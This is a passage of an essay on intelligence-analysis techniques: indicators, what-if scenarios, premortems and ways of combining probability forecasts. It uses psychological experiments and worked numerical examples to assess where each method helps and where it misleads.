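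Huber notes that some of his indicators fit more than one scenario, such as online purchases, which appear in three of the four. This overlap need not matter to the police, who would want to stop any of the attacks. But online purchases also fit ordinary drug dealing, and that matters a great deal, because an indicator is useful only if it is much more probable when the event is coming than when it isn't. The same test of diagnostic evidence applies in ACH.

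The difference can be large, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody in a region is preparing such an attack this year. Police have an 80% chance of detecting suspicious online purchases if somebody is, and a 40% chance if nobody is. Detecting the purchases doubles the odds of an attack being prepared from 1:999 to 2:999, so the probability rises from 0.1% to 0.2%.

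Now suppose police find that the buyers have also been watching several public venues. The chance of finding this is only 30% if an attack is coming, but 0.1% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 300, and

(1/999) × 300 = 0.30

which is a probability of about 23%. The purchases were the sign that an attack would most reliably produce, and they were nearly worthless as a warning.

The ranking of the two indicators reverses when police look and find nothing. If police look for suspicious purchases and find none, the probability of an attack falls by about two-thirds (0.2/0.6 = 1/3). If they find nobody watching venues, it falls by only 30%, because most attackers would have escaped notice anyway. An analyst who wants reassurance therefore needs different indicators from one who wants warning. Huber's skilled individual working alone leaves so few signs that finding none barely lowers the probability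 of an attack.

An indicator can fail in other ways:

- It may come too late. Huber mentions emergency teams overwhelmed by patients with breathing trouble, which would help doctors recognise an attack but not help police prevent one.
- It may be too vague. "Large purchases" needs a quantity, or two analysts looking at the same records will disagree about whether it has occurred.
- Nobody may be in a position to see it, or nobody may have the job of looking.

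Heuer and Pherson suggest testing a draft list of indicators by rating how likely each one is under every scenario, then dropping those that are about equally likely under all of them. The scenarios should include one in which nothing unusual happens, since that is usually the one the analyst most needs to rule out.

The primer's own method for interpreting the results is cruder. Analysts list indicators for each scenario, review the lists regularly, and judge which scenario is emerging by how many of its indicators have changed. As in an ACH matrix, counting can let five weak indicators outweigh one strong one. It also favors scenarios with longer lists, because more of their indicators can change.

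Regular reviews of indicators have a good rationale, though. The CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), a training aid based on more than two dozen surprises between 1939 and 2010, recommends monitoring and reassessing indicators to anticipate sudden hostile actions such as surprise attacks, which somebody has to plan and prepare. For events that may have no planner, such as the fall of a government or a financial panic, it puts more weight on finding weaknesses in the whole system. The training aid covers only cases in which somebody was surprised, so it can't show how often the same signs appeared and nothing followed. The CIA also lists fear of crying wolf among the reasons analysts don't warn, and indicators that often give false alarms would make that fear reasonable.

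### How imagining an event changes its probability

Huber claims that what-if analysis reduces bias by directing attention to what would lead up to an event. Decades of psychological research suggest it may also introduce bias, because people who imagine an event then tend to think it more likely.

Shortly before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 students took part in an experiment reported in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978). Those asked to imagine Jimmy Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than did those asked to imagine Gerald Ford winning. In another experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team that had been champions the year before. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they didn't predict a better season record.

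Some of Carroll's students also had to explain the event they had imagined, but this made no further difference. He thought that people judge an event's probability partly by how easily it comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic.

Explaining an event seems to make people think it more likely even when they know it is hypothetical. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, describe a 1977 study by Ross and colleagues in which people read the case histories of psychiatric patients and then explained why a patient might later have committed suicide, for example, or given money to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was invented but still rated it as more likely. In a separate study, people still had extra confidence in a theory a week after explaining it, so an analyst can't expect the effect to have worn off by the time she edits her paper.

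The most relevant explanation comes from Koehler's (1991) review of this research, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*. He argues that people who explain or imagine something temporarily treat it as true and then check how well it accounts for the evidence. While they do so, they frame the problem differently, interpret evidence in its favour and look for different information, which makes other possibilities seem less likely. He concludes that any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it. What-if analysis begins with such a task, because analysts first assume that the event has happened.

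Later work supports the general finding. Tešić and Hahn write that research has consistently found that explaining an event raises confidence in it, and that people find simple explanations easier to believe. This is awkward for what-if analysis because a well-written path is usually simple. Repeating the exercise can also strengthen the effect, so an analyst who imagines the event again whenever she checks its indicators may find it increasingly likely.

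People's estimates of small probabilities may be especially easy to change. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors read about a murder case in which the defendant's DNA matched the evidence and he claimed the match was a coincidence. They took his claim more seriously when the description made it easy to imagine other people whose DNA would also match.

The higher probabilities may still be more accurate. Carter won the election, so the students who imagined him winning ended up closer to the truth. Carroll showed that two groups with the same evidence gave different answers because he had asked them to picture different outcomes. If an analyst has been ignoring a real danger, a what-if exercise may improve her estimate. If she says 1% and the true figure is 5%, an exercise that takes her to 4% has helped. If the true figure is 0.1%, the same exercise has made her error much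 worse. She can't tell by feel which of these has happened.

### Splitting an event into parts

Both techniques encourage analysts to find several paths to an event. If analysts give each path a probability, the unpacking effect is likely to make those probabilities add up to more than the probability they would give the event as a whole.

David Mandel measured this in two experiments, published in 2005, in which undergraduates forecast the probability of terrorism. Some forecasts were about terrorism as a whole, and others split it into attacks by al-Qaeda and attacks by people unconnected with al-Qaeda. Participants gave the two parts a combined probability 2.4 times that of the whole. At that ratio, a forecast of 20% for terrorism as a whole would correspond to a total of 48% for the two parts.

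Some excess could be legitimate, because both kinds of attack might happen in the same period. But neither part can be more probable than the whole, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than twice that of the whole. A ratio of 2.4 therefore breaks the rules of probability on any reading of the question.

Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, explains why this happens. People judge a possibility by how much support for it comes to mind, and a broad label such as "terrorism" doesn't bring every version of it to mind. Listing the versions reminds people of the ones they left out. On this account, the total for the parts may be too high, the figure for the whole may be too low, or both.

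The theory also predicts that people will do better with only two exclusive possibilities, as the British analysts in the ACH trial did. As a precaution, after exploring many paths, an analyst can ask for the probability that the event happens by any path and the probability that it doesn't. The total for the explored paths should not exceed the probability that the event happens.

### Tetlock's scenario experiments

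The most worrying evidence about scenarios comes from Philip Tetlock, who asked political experts to work through different futures for Canada and the Japanese economy. He reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, and the economist Bryan Caplan summarised them on Econlib (2006).

Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%. Afterwards, they rated nearly every outcome as more likely, and their probabilities for Canada's possible futures added up to 158% on average. Their forecasts became less accurate because they had raised the probabilities of things that didn't happen.

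Tetlock's explanation is that an abstract possibility turns into a series of vivid ones. Quebec secedes, then the Maritime provinces cling to Ontario, then Alberta considers joining the United States. Each step is plausible once the previous one is in place, but adding steps can only make the whole story less probable. If Quebec has a 20% chance of seceding, and each of the two later steps then has a 30% chance, the full sequence has a probability of

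0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.018

or about 2%. An analyst who has just spent an afternoon writing the story is unlikely to feel that it is so improbable.

Scaling the probabilities back to a total of 100% doesn't necessarily correct them. Suppose an expert's probabilities changed as follows. The figures are invented, but their total after the exercise matches Tetlock's average.

| Outcome | Before | After | After, scaled to 100% |
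|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays together | 70% | 79% | 50% |
| Quebec alone leaves | 20% | 45% | 28% |
| Canada breaks up more widely | 10% | 34% | 22% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **158%** | **100%** |

The scaled figures are coherent, but the expert now gives Canada only an even chance of staying together. Since it did stay together, her Brier score worsened from 0.14 to 0.38. The scenarios inflated the unlikely outcomes more than the likely one, and there is no way to calculate how much of that change to undo.

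The exercise did the most harm to the probability estimates of specialists on the country in question who also had a flexible style of thinking. Tetlock called such thinkers foxes, because they draw on many ideas, and contrasted them with hedgehogs, who interpret events through one big theory. Foxes were generally the better forecasters in his research, but here their openness led them to take too many scenarios seriously. Hedgehogs dismissed the odd scenarios and were harmed less. If an agency has its most knowledgeable and open-minded analysts run what-if exercises, their estimates may be the ones that suffer most.

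This comparison is limited, partly because Tetlock's experts worked through many scenarios, while a what-if analysis may contain one or two. Most of the changes they considered also didn't happen, which makes any exercise that raises estimates of the probability of change look bad. If Quebec had seceded after its close referendum in 1995, the same inflated estimates might have scored quite well.

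### When considering alternatives helps

Other experiments have found that considering alternatives makes people's judgements more balanced. Hirt and Markman gave 307 students information about two firefighters, one successful and one unsuccessful, and asked how taking risks is related to success in the job. Each firefighter had given two risky and two cautious answers on a test, so the information showed no relationship at all. Some students first explained why a particular relationship might exist, and some then explained a different one. Afterwards they estimated the real correlation, from −1 to 1:

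| What the students explained | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.32 |
| Only why risk-takers might do worse | −0.17 |
| Only why there might be no relationship | 0.29 |
| Only why risk-takers might do better | 0.65 |
| Two different relationships | 0.26 to 0.33, depending on the pair |

Explaining one relationship shifted the students' estimates strongly toward it, but explaining a second removed this effect, whichever came first. Explaining why there might be no relationship worked as well as explaining the opposite one. Hirt and Markman think a second explanation reminds people that the outcome is less predictable than it seemed, which leads them to consider other possibilities too. The students' written reasons fit this account, because those who had explained two relationships were just as likely to mention one they hadn't explained as one they had.

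But the second explanation only corrected the bias that the first had caused, and didn't change people's original opinion. The firefighters' answers showed no relationship, yet the students who had explained two relationships still estimated about 0.3, like those who had explained none. They may have been drawing on reasonable beliefs about firefighting. In an earlier experiment by Anderson with similar material, a second explanation reduced the bias, but people kept some preference for the relationship they had explained first.

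These results may differ from Tetlock's partly because of how people gave their answers. The students marked one point on a scale from a negative relationship to a positive one, so moving towards one possibility meant moving away from another. Tetlock's experts gave each outcome its own probability, so all the probabilities could rise together. This is an inference, since nobody ran the two tasks side by side, but it suggests that analysts should judge all the outcomes together and make the probabilities add up to 100%.

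The effect also depends on how many outcomes someone is considering at the start. If they have fixed on one, the exercise can reduce their overconfidence. Tetlock's foxes were already considering several, so they had less overconfidence to reduce and could more easily overcorrect.

In a later experiment, Hirt and Markman found that an alternative had to seem plausible to correct people's judgements, so a far-fetched what-if scenario may not change an overconfident analyst's mind. But a plausible scenario is also easy to imagine, which leads people to overestimate its probability. The scenarios most likely to change a fixed opinion are therefore probably also the most likely to mislead an analyst who didn't have one.

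Several good explanations can also create a false sense of completeness. Litchfield and Fan (2007), in *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation*, gave people a problem without a list of possible answers. In the problem, a manager responsible for about 100 fast-food restaurants blamed staff theft on lazy and dishonest employees, and denied that the restaurants' own managers could be at fault. People who had to think of more than one explanation produced better alternatives and were more willing to wait and collect information before acting. But some also felt that having several good explanations meant they no longer needed more data. An analyst with three well-developed paths to an event could likewise stop looking for others too early.

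These results suggest an easy change to what-if exercises. Analysts can write down their estimate of the event's probability before they start, explain how the event happened, and then write an equally detailed account of how it failed to happen before revising the estimate. If the estimate has risen, they should be able to name a fact or an argument that justifies the increase. Step 6 of high-impact/low-probability analysis already covers part of this, because listing what could prevent the event begins to explain why it might not occur. The primer's what-if procedure has no equivalent step.

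### The shortage of direct trials

Most of this evidence comes from students, and from tasks that resemble only part of either technique. Few trials have tested what-if or high-impact/low-probability analysis directly, which fits the general lack of testing that RAND found. Neither technique is among the three that Coulthart found well supported. Litchfield and Fan say rigorous studies of scenario planning, the similar method used in business, are also scarce. Both techniques would also be difficult to study in finished papers, since only one of the 63 that Artner and colleagues read openly used a what-if exercise and none used high-impact/low-probability analysis.

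Scenario training has had at least one large test, in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that Tetlock helped to lead. According to Collins's *Better forecasting*, forecasters received less than an hour of training a year, in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. Collins describes the training as a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their judgement. But the scenario course also taught forecasters to examine their assumptions and make their probabilities add up to 100%, the rule Tetlock's experts had broken. Any benefit from that course might have come from those lessons rather than the scenarios.

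A trial of what-if analysis itself would have to measure more than accuracy, because the technique's supporters mainly want analysts to notice danger sooner. Researchers could give two groups of analysts the same unlikely event and have one group write out how it could happen and what signs would point to it. Both groups would then read reports in batches, with early signs of the event planted in some sets and only harmless lookalikes in others. The researchers could record how soon each group raised the alarm, how often it gave false alarms, and how its probabilities changed. The what-if group might well give worse probabilities but catch the planted signs earlier, and an agency would then have to decide whether it needed accurate probabilities or early warning more.

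## The premortem

In a premortem, people imagine the failure of their own plan while they can still improve it, whereas what-if analysis deals with events in the outside world. Gary Klein invented the exercise so that project teams would hear from members who were keeping quiet about their doubts. Intelligence analysts also use premortems to test judgements, though the exercise then works rather differently.

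### Klein's procedure

The procedure that Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes comes down to five steps:

1. The leader explains the plan to the team at the start of the project.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down, alone, every reason they can think of for the failure. Klein particularly wants the reasons that people would normally be too tactful to mention.
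4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason that nobody has given yet. They keep going until they have recorded every reason.
5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

The exercise is run early because a plan is easiest to change before anyone has signed a contract or promised a date. But people also need to know enough about the plan to say how it would fail. FM Magazine's *The premortem* describes an investor named Huston who waits until his team is about three-quarters of the way through investigating a company, then asks them to imagine that a year has passed and the investment has failed completely. By then they can be specific because they have had serious discussions with the company's managers, and they haven't yet bought anything. They have also put a lot of work into the deal, which may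 make them reluctant to abandon it.

The leader says that the project has failed instead of asking what might go wrong, because a confident team can answer that question with "not much". The announcement also makes reasons for failure count as helpful contributions. McDermott (2023) remembers attending one of Klein's project meetings as a new graduate, about twenty years earlier. Klein described a future in which the project had failed and asked for reasons, and she felt she had to say something insightful to show that she belonged in the room. In most meetings, a new employee who felt that pressure would probably not criticise the plan.

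People write alone before anyone speaks so that they don't follow the first speaker. *Premortem*, by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, cites a review of experiments in which groups brainstorming together produced fewer distinct ideas than people brainstorming individually. Klein doesn't say why the project manager should read first, but it may reassure the others to hear the person in charge criticise the plan. The reasons are not anonymous, though, so someone afraid of the manager can still leave one off the list.

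Klein gives two examples of problems that premortems revealed. One team was preparing to supply algorithms to military planners of air campaigns. A member who had said nothing during the long opening meeting pointed out in the premortem that one algorithm wouldn't easily fit on some of the laptops in the field, so planners who needed quick results would wait hours for them. The algorithm's developers then revealed that they already had a powerful shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention. The team used it, and the project succeeded. In the other example, an executive imagined that a research project had failed because the team had no time to prepare a business case before a company review. Nobody had mentioned a deadline in the 90-minute kickoff meeting, and the project manager quickly changed the plan.

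These are the inventor's own examples, and both problems might have come up later anyway. The examples also suggest that a premortem can help in two ways. It may make people think of new causes of failure, or it may make it safe to mention causes they already knew about, as the laptop expert and the developers did. Students assessing a stranger's plan have no manager to offend, so an experiment of that kind can test only the first effect. If the main benefit in real teams is candour, such experiments won't measure most of it.

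### Premortems of a judgement

An analyst often has a judgement to test, such as "this government will survive the year", rather than a plan to improve. Her group then assumes that the judgement is wrong. The CIA recommends this in its 2013 training aid on surprise. The agency hopes the exercise will stop analysts from settling on an answer too early or assuming that present trends will continue, and help them find hypotheses that explain awkward new data.

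A case in the training aid shows how this might work. In 1962, US intelligence confirmed that the Soviet Union was building anti-aircraft missile sites in western Cuba. Sherman Kent's estimating office and most of the other agencies thought the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would not secretly put nuclear missiles there too, because it would be too risky and out of character. Suppose they had assumed this judgement was wrong and tried to explain why. They knew Moscow was increasingly anxious about the strategic balance, which gave Khrushchev a motive. He might have accepted the risk if he expected to reveal the missiles only once they were ready to fire. The analysts would then have had to ask what the anti-aircraft sites were protecting, and so would have known where to look for nuclear missiles.

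John McCone, the director of the CIA, did reason this way, and he was right, but he used no premortem. The anti-aircraft sites also made sense as a defence against an American invasion. Kent argued afterwards that no method could predict exactly when an opponent was about to make a badly wrong decision. A premortem is still useful if it makes analysts consider that possibility and check for it.

The CIA also suggests premortems of a potential victim's defences. The group imagines that a surprise attack has succeeded and looks for the weaknesses that made it possible. This is much closer to what Klein had in mind, because the defenders can fix the weaknesses they find.

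That opportunity to fix things is the main difference between the two versions. A project team that finds a possible cause of failure can often remove it, and may benefit even if the project would have succeeded anyway. An analyst can't make her judgement true, but she can add a hypothesis, ask for more information or lower her confidence. The research on explanation that Koehler reviewed suggests she will tend to lower her confidence even if the judgement is sound.

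### The claim of a 30% gain

The only research Klein's article cites in support of the technique was published in 1989 by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to Klein, they found that imagining that an event has already happened increases the ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Advocates of premortems now routinely cite this figure.

Collins points out in *The premortem* that people gave about 30% more reasons, but the researchers did not assess how good the reasons were. They had no obvious way to check whether a reason was correct, since an imagined event has no real cause. With a 30% increase, someone who normally lists ten reasons would list 13. The extra three might include the fault that would have made the project fail, or they might be trivial.

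"The project has failed" is about the past and is certain, while "the project might fail" is neither. Either difference could explain why people give more reasons. Klein calls the effect "prospective hindsight", which emphasizes looking back. Collins describes it as an effect of certainty: people give more reasons for an event that has definitely happened than for one that may happen. If he is right, a leader could say "this project will fail next year, so tell me why" and get much the same list, but asking what could go wrong would lose the benefit, however vividly the leader described the future.

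### What the trials measured

Later researchers tested premortems themselves. They measured three different kinds of outcome: whether people became less confident in a plan, whether they found more or better reasons why it might fail, and whether they got better results. The main findings were:

| People and task | Comparison | Confidence | Reasons for failure | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 178 students, lockdown plan for H1N1 flu | Other ways of evaluating a plan | Fell about twice as much | | |
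| 53 students, university password reset | Imagined success, or an unrelated task | Fell more | | |
| 101 managers and engineers, new torpedo fuse | Brainstorming | | More good ones | Better proposed changes |
| 72 people, their own group's engineering plan | Imagining the worst case | | No clear difference in number | |
| 82 people, an unfamiliar plan | Imagining the worst case | | More | |
| About 50 army cadets, field challenges | Usual planning | | | Fewer errors |
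| 2,345 people online, predictions and goals | Mainly imagined success | Lower | More causes outside their control | No difference in action taken |

#### Confidence

Premortems fairly reliably make people less confident. In the flu trial by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), students assessed the plan under one of five conditions. Collins reports that imagining the plan had failed lowered confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. Listing the cons also makes people concentrate on a plan's faults, so assuming failure seems to lower confidence further than that focus alone does.

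The students then suggested solutions, and their confidence in the plan rose again, most among those who had done the premortem. This rise could be reasonable, because a plan with its faults repaired deserves more confidence. It could also mean that people feel reassured once they have written something next to each problem. The researchers could not tell which, because nobody carried out the plan.

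In the password trial, Keysor and colleagues told students to imagine an email from their university's IT department saying that there had been a possible security breach and that they had five days to change their passwords or lose access to the network. Some students imagined that the plan had completely failed (the premortem), others imagined that it had completely succeeded, and a control group did an unrelated task. Only the premortem group's change in confidence differed from the control group's. The control group is useful because imagining success can raise confidence by itself, as it did for the students who pictured Jimmy Carter winning. Compared only with a group that imagined success, a premortem could look effective just because it didn't raise confidence.

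The same researchers had 43 other students do a premortem alone or with group discussion, and found no clear difference in confidence. With so few people, they had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so the result doesn't show that groups and individuals do equally well. Keysor and colleagues also write that the premortem led to better ideas, but they report only ratings of confidence and understanding.

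Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer report the largest trials in *Problems with Premortems*. They recruited 937 people to predict basketball playoff results, 708 to predict fantasy football results and 615 to set themselves a health goal. Another 85 solved anagrams in a pilot study. After making a prediction or setting a goal, some participants imagined that things had gone badly and listed at least two reasons. Depending on the study, others imagined a good result, gave reasons without being told to imagine a good or bad one, or did nothing. The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining a good result.

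#### Reasons

The best evidence about the quality of reasons comes from a trial by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), which Collins also describes. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Each team then had 45 minutes to identify risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that previously exploded only on contact, and to recommend changes.

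A panel of senior academics scored the work without knowing which method each team had used. A risk counted as high quality if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. Premortem teams found more of these risks and proposed more effective changes. The plan was based on a real case, and premortem teams were also better at identifying the serious problems that had surprised the original planners.

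This is close to the ideal test for a list of reasons, but the number of teams was small. The 101 people worked in teams of four to six, which makes 17 to 25 teams, or roughly ten for each method. The comparison also doesn't show that brainstorming teams would have missed the problems if someone had simply told them to focus on failure.

Two experiments connected with Michigan Technological University compared the premortem with imagining the worst case. In the first, 72 members of university organisations examined their own group's plan for an engineering task, and the two methods produced about the same number of reasons for failure and solutions. The reasons fell into different categories, so the methods seem to have directed people's attention to different parts of the plan. In the second, 82 people examined a complicated plan that was new to them, and the premortem produced more reasons.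 Teams normally run a premortem on their own plan, so the first result may be more relevant. If so, the premortem may produce only slightly more reasons than other ways of imagining disaster.

Listing more reasons why a plan could fail doesn't always make people less confident in it. Some psychologists have argued that people also notice how hard it is to think of reasons. Three ways to fail come to mind quickly and make failure seem likely, but somebody who struggles to list 12 may conclude that failure is unlikely. On this account, finding 12 ways to fail has much the same effect as finding three ways to succeed. A leader who demands a dozen reasons from each person might therefore accidentally reassure them. Klein's instruction to write down every possible reason for a few minutes probably avoids the problem, because people can stop when they run out.

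#### Results

Only one of these trials clearly measured whether people carried out a task better. *Premortem light* (2016) reports that 48 members of Michigan Tech's officer training corps attempted six unfamiliar field challenges in small teams. Each team used a short premortem on half of the challenges and its normal way of checking plans on the other half. With the premortem, teams made fewer errors and were less likely to get stuck on one idea, and they took no longer overall. (Accounts of what seem to be the same exercises give the number of cadets as either 48 or 52.)

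Since each team tried both methods, differences in ability between teams can't explain the result. Practice might explain it, if more teams used the premortem on the later challenges. The cadets also learned within minutes whether a plan had worked, and most of their mistakes were presumably ones they could foresee. A three-year project that depends on suppliers, budgets and politics can fail in far more ways, and the people running it have far less opportunity to learn which of their fears were justified.

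Gandhi and colleagues' results are less encouraging. Their participants could improve their results, for example by doing more research or changing a prediction, but those who had done a premortem were no more likely to do so. They also blamed more of their imagined failures on causes outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. This is often reasonable for a basketball prediction, because someone at home can't affect the game, but blaming outside causes gives a person with a health goal nothing to change.

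These people worked alone on small personal tasks, and nobody was responsible for turning their reasons into changes. In Klein's procedure the project manager has to do that. The finding is therefore weak evidence against a full premortem, but it suggests that people may not act on their doubts if the exercise ends with listing them.

The evidence from real organisations is mostly testimonials. EFCOG, an association of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina. The reviewers concluded that the technique is much better at drawing out risks. But they chose to study it because people at the site already credited it with great success, and the number of risks a team identifies doesn't show whether its project went better.

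### When lower confidence helps

Many accounts treat a fall in confidence as a success in itself, but as Chang and his colleagues warned about structured techniques in general, it helps only people who were too confident. Suppose that a premortem takes 20 points off every team's estimate of its chance of success, and that managers approve any project whose team gives it at least a 65% chance:

| | Overconfident team | Accurate team | Underconfident team |
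|---|---|---|---|
| Real chance of success | 60% | 80% | 85% |
| Estimate before the premortem | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Estimate after the premortem | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Error before | 30 points | 0 points | 15 points |
| Error after | 10 points | 20 points | 35 points |

Only the overconfident team's estimate has improved, and the effect on decisions is worse still. Before the premortem, the managers would have approved all three projects and been wrong about one. Afterwards, they approve only the project they should have rejected, so they are wrong about all three.

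A premortem would be more useful if it lowered confidence in bad plans more than in good ones. The student trials can't show whether it does, because everyone in each trial judged the same plan. Researchers could test this by giving half the participants a sound plan and the other half the same plan with a serious fault added. If confidence in both plans fell by 20 points, the premortem would be making people more pessimistic regardless of the plan's quality.

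Project teams usually seem to be too confident. Klein notes how often projects fail, and psychologists have repeatedly found that people underestimate how long their own tasks will take, as Heuer did when writing his book. Intelligence analysts may be underconfident, judging by the forecasts Mandel and Barnes checked. An exercise that lowers confidence is therefore easier to justify for a project plan than for an intelligence judgement. An organisation can find out whether its estimates are too confident or not confident enough by comparing past ones with what happened.

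The strongest argument for a project premortem is that it can lead a team to find and repair a fault. If the overconfident team does this, its real chance of success might rise from 60% to 75%, which is worthwhile even if the team still estimates 90%.

### How premortems go wrong

Some teams hold a premortem after the decision. If the organisation has already signed the contract and announced the launch date, the project manager can't do much with the list of problems, and people who raise serious ones may only seem disloyal. The team can still use a late premortem to choose warning signs or prepare for trouble, but it should know that the exercise has no other use by then. A manager might also hold one at this stage mainly so that they can say the team considered the risks.

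Another mistake is to accept vague causes. "Poor communication" and "lack of resources" could explain the failure of almost any project, so they don't identify a weakness in this one. The complaint about the algorithm was useful because it named the equipment, the delay and the people who would suffer from it. The leader can ask each person what went wrong first, who noticed, and what they could have done about it earlier. Those questions also help with causes outside the team's control. In a premortem Klein describes, one executive suggested that a billion-dollar environmental project had "failed" because interest faded when the chief executive retired. The team couldn't prevent the retirement, but it could find other senior supporters beforehand.

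Identifying a specific cause is of little use unless someone is responsible for dealing with it. In a 1932 exercise, about 150 US Navy carrier planes "attacked" Pearl Harbor shortly before dawn on a Sunday. The umpires initially called the attack a complete success. According to one historical assessment cited by the CIA, naval commanders failed to absorb the lessons or pass them on, while Japanese planners seem to have studied them closely. The Navy had found a serious weakness almost ten years before Japan exploited it. Under Klein's procedure, the project manager looks for improvements, but nobody is required to make them. It would help to give each important cause an owner, a deadline and a date for checking that the change has worked.

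Klein himself complained about misuse of the premortem in a 2019 paper, *Rendering a Powerful Tool Flaccid: The Misuse of Premortems on Wall Street*, written with Paul Sonkin and Paul Johnson, two former investors who have taught finance. In an interview for Capital Allocators' *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis*, the three discussed when the technique falls short. Investors already have formal ways to assess risk, so they could easily apply the name "premortem" to an ordinary list of things that might go wrong. Klein sharply distinguished the two in his 2007 article, because the ordinary version lets people go on assuming that the investment will probably succeed.

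Miller and Rosenblum (2017) warn that in government, the results of a premortem, or even the fact that officials held one, could leak to the press or Congress and reduce support for a strategy. Some participants may also use the exercise to weaken a plan, or to delay it while they try to remove every risk, even though a plan with very little risk may also offer very little benefit. If a team finds 20 possible causes of failure and each takes a week to fix, fixing them one after another would delay the project by more than four months.

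Because of these dangers, Miller and Rosenblum held their own premortems quietly, within a trusted group, and kept no written record. That may well have made people more candid, but it gave up the auditable record that Gustafson and other defenders of structured techniques value most. Without it, nobody can check later whether the list included what went wrong, or whether anyone made the changes. One compromise is to record each cause and its fix without saying who suggested it. The record could still leak, but it would be harder to use against the person who spoke up.

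## Adding forecasts, averaging and language models to the exercise

Most structured techniques end with a ranking, a scenario or a list of reasons. If the analyst has also written down probabilities, a colleague can often improve them with a few minutes of arithmetic, or average them with other people's. A scenario can be broken into questions for forecasters, whose answers can later be checked against what happens. In 2026 researchers also tested language models that run the techniques themselves.

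### Making the numbers add up

Coherentization adjusts a set of probabilities by the smallest amount that makes them coherent. The researchers behind the trial of 50 British analysts illustrate it with someone who gives four exclusive and exhaustive hypotheses probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. These add up to 1.2, which is 0.2 too much, so each gives up a quarter of the excess:

{0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3} → {0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.25}

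"Smallest" refers to straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

√(0.05² + 0.05² + 0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.1

The adjusted probabilities are the four closest to the originals that add up to 1. The distance between the two sets also measures how incoherent the analyst was. It is 0 if the original numbers already added up to 1, and 0.5 if the analyst wrote 50% four times.

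A simpler method is to divide each number by the total, which here gives 0.17, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.25. The choice of method matters more when one hypothesis is very unlikely. Suppose an analyst writes 50%, 50%, 50% and 2%. Dividing by the total gives the unlikely hypothesis 1.3%. The smallest-change method would subtract 13 points from each, but that would make the unlikely hypothesis negative, so it sets that one to 0% and the others to 33.3%. Dividing is therefore the better method for studying an unlikely disaster, because the other method can reduce the disaster's probability to zero.

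In the British trial, the analysts' probabilities were on average 23 percentage points from the correct ones. Coherentization cut this to 15 points. Dividing each analyst's probabilities by their total cut it slightly more, to 13 points, but the trial used only one problem with one set of correct answers, so it doesn't show which method is better in general. The adjusted answers were still poor, since writing 25% for every tribe would have been about as accurate.

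### Averaging several analysts

When the researchers also averaged the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts, the error fell to 9 points, 61% below its starting level. The researchers put randomly generated answers through the same procedure, and averaging reduced the error by a similar proportion. They therefore warned against crediting the improvement to the wisdom of crowds.

| Average error, in percentage points | As first given | Adjusted to total 100% | Adjusted, then averaged |
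|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 23 | 15 | 9 |
| Random answers | 33 | 21 | about 13.5 |

(The last figure follows from symmetry. If enough random answers go into the average, it settles at 25% for each tribe.)

Averaging has this effect because errors in opposite directions cancel. If one analyst is 20 points too high and another is 10 points too low, their errors average 15 points, but the average of their answers is only 5 points too high. The average answer can never be further from the truth than the analysts are on average, regardless of how much they know.

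The ranking of the hypotheses is better evidence of the analysts' knowledge. As the researchers averaged more analysts' answers together, the ranking of the four tribes moved closer to the correct order, which did not happen with random answers. Each analyst's answers contained a lot of random error but leaned slightly towards the correct order, and averaging removed the error while preserving the lean.

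Averaging also preserves shared biases. Nearly all the ACH users had left out the tribes' population shares, and averaging their estimates can't restore that information. Averaging all 50 analysts' estimates gave an error of 9 points, hardly better than the 9.5-point error from copying down the population shares.

An agency can benefit from averaging the estimates of just two or three analysts. Going from one analyst to two, and from two to three, clearly improved the odds of a smaller error, but adding a fourth made no clear difference. The researchers also tried giving more weight to analysts whose original numbers were more coherent. Someone who answered 50% to everything got 8% of the weight of someone perfectly coherent. This weighting did slightly worse than a plain average. It had worked well in earlier studies that used general-knowledge questions, perhaps because coherent people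 there also knew more facts, whereas everyone in the tribe task was given the same facts.

A plain average can be too cautious. Suppose two analysts start at 50–50, each reads a different and independent report, and each arrives at 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone who had read both reports would multiply the odds:

(7/3) × (7/3) = 5.4

which is a probability of 84%, while the average is still 70%. If they had both read the same report, 70% would be right. For this reason forecasting teams often push an average further from 50%. Mandel and Barnes removed much of the underconfidence in real intelligence forecasts by making them more extreme afterwards. An agency can only work out how far to push by comparing its past forecasts with what happened, and many agencies keep no such record.

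### What the forecasting tournaments found

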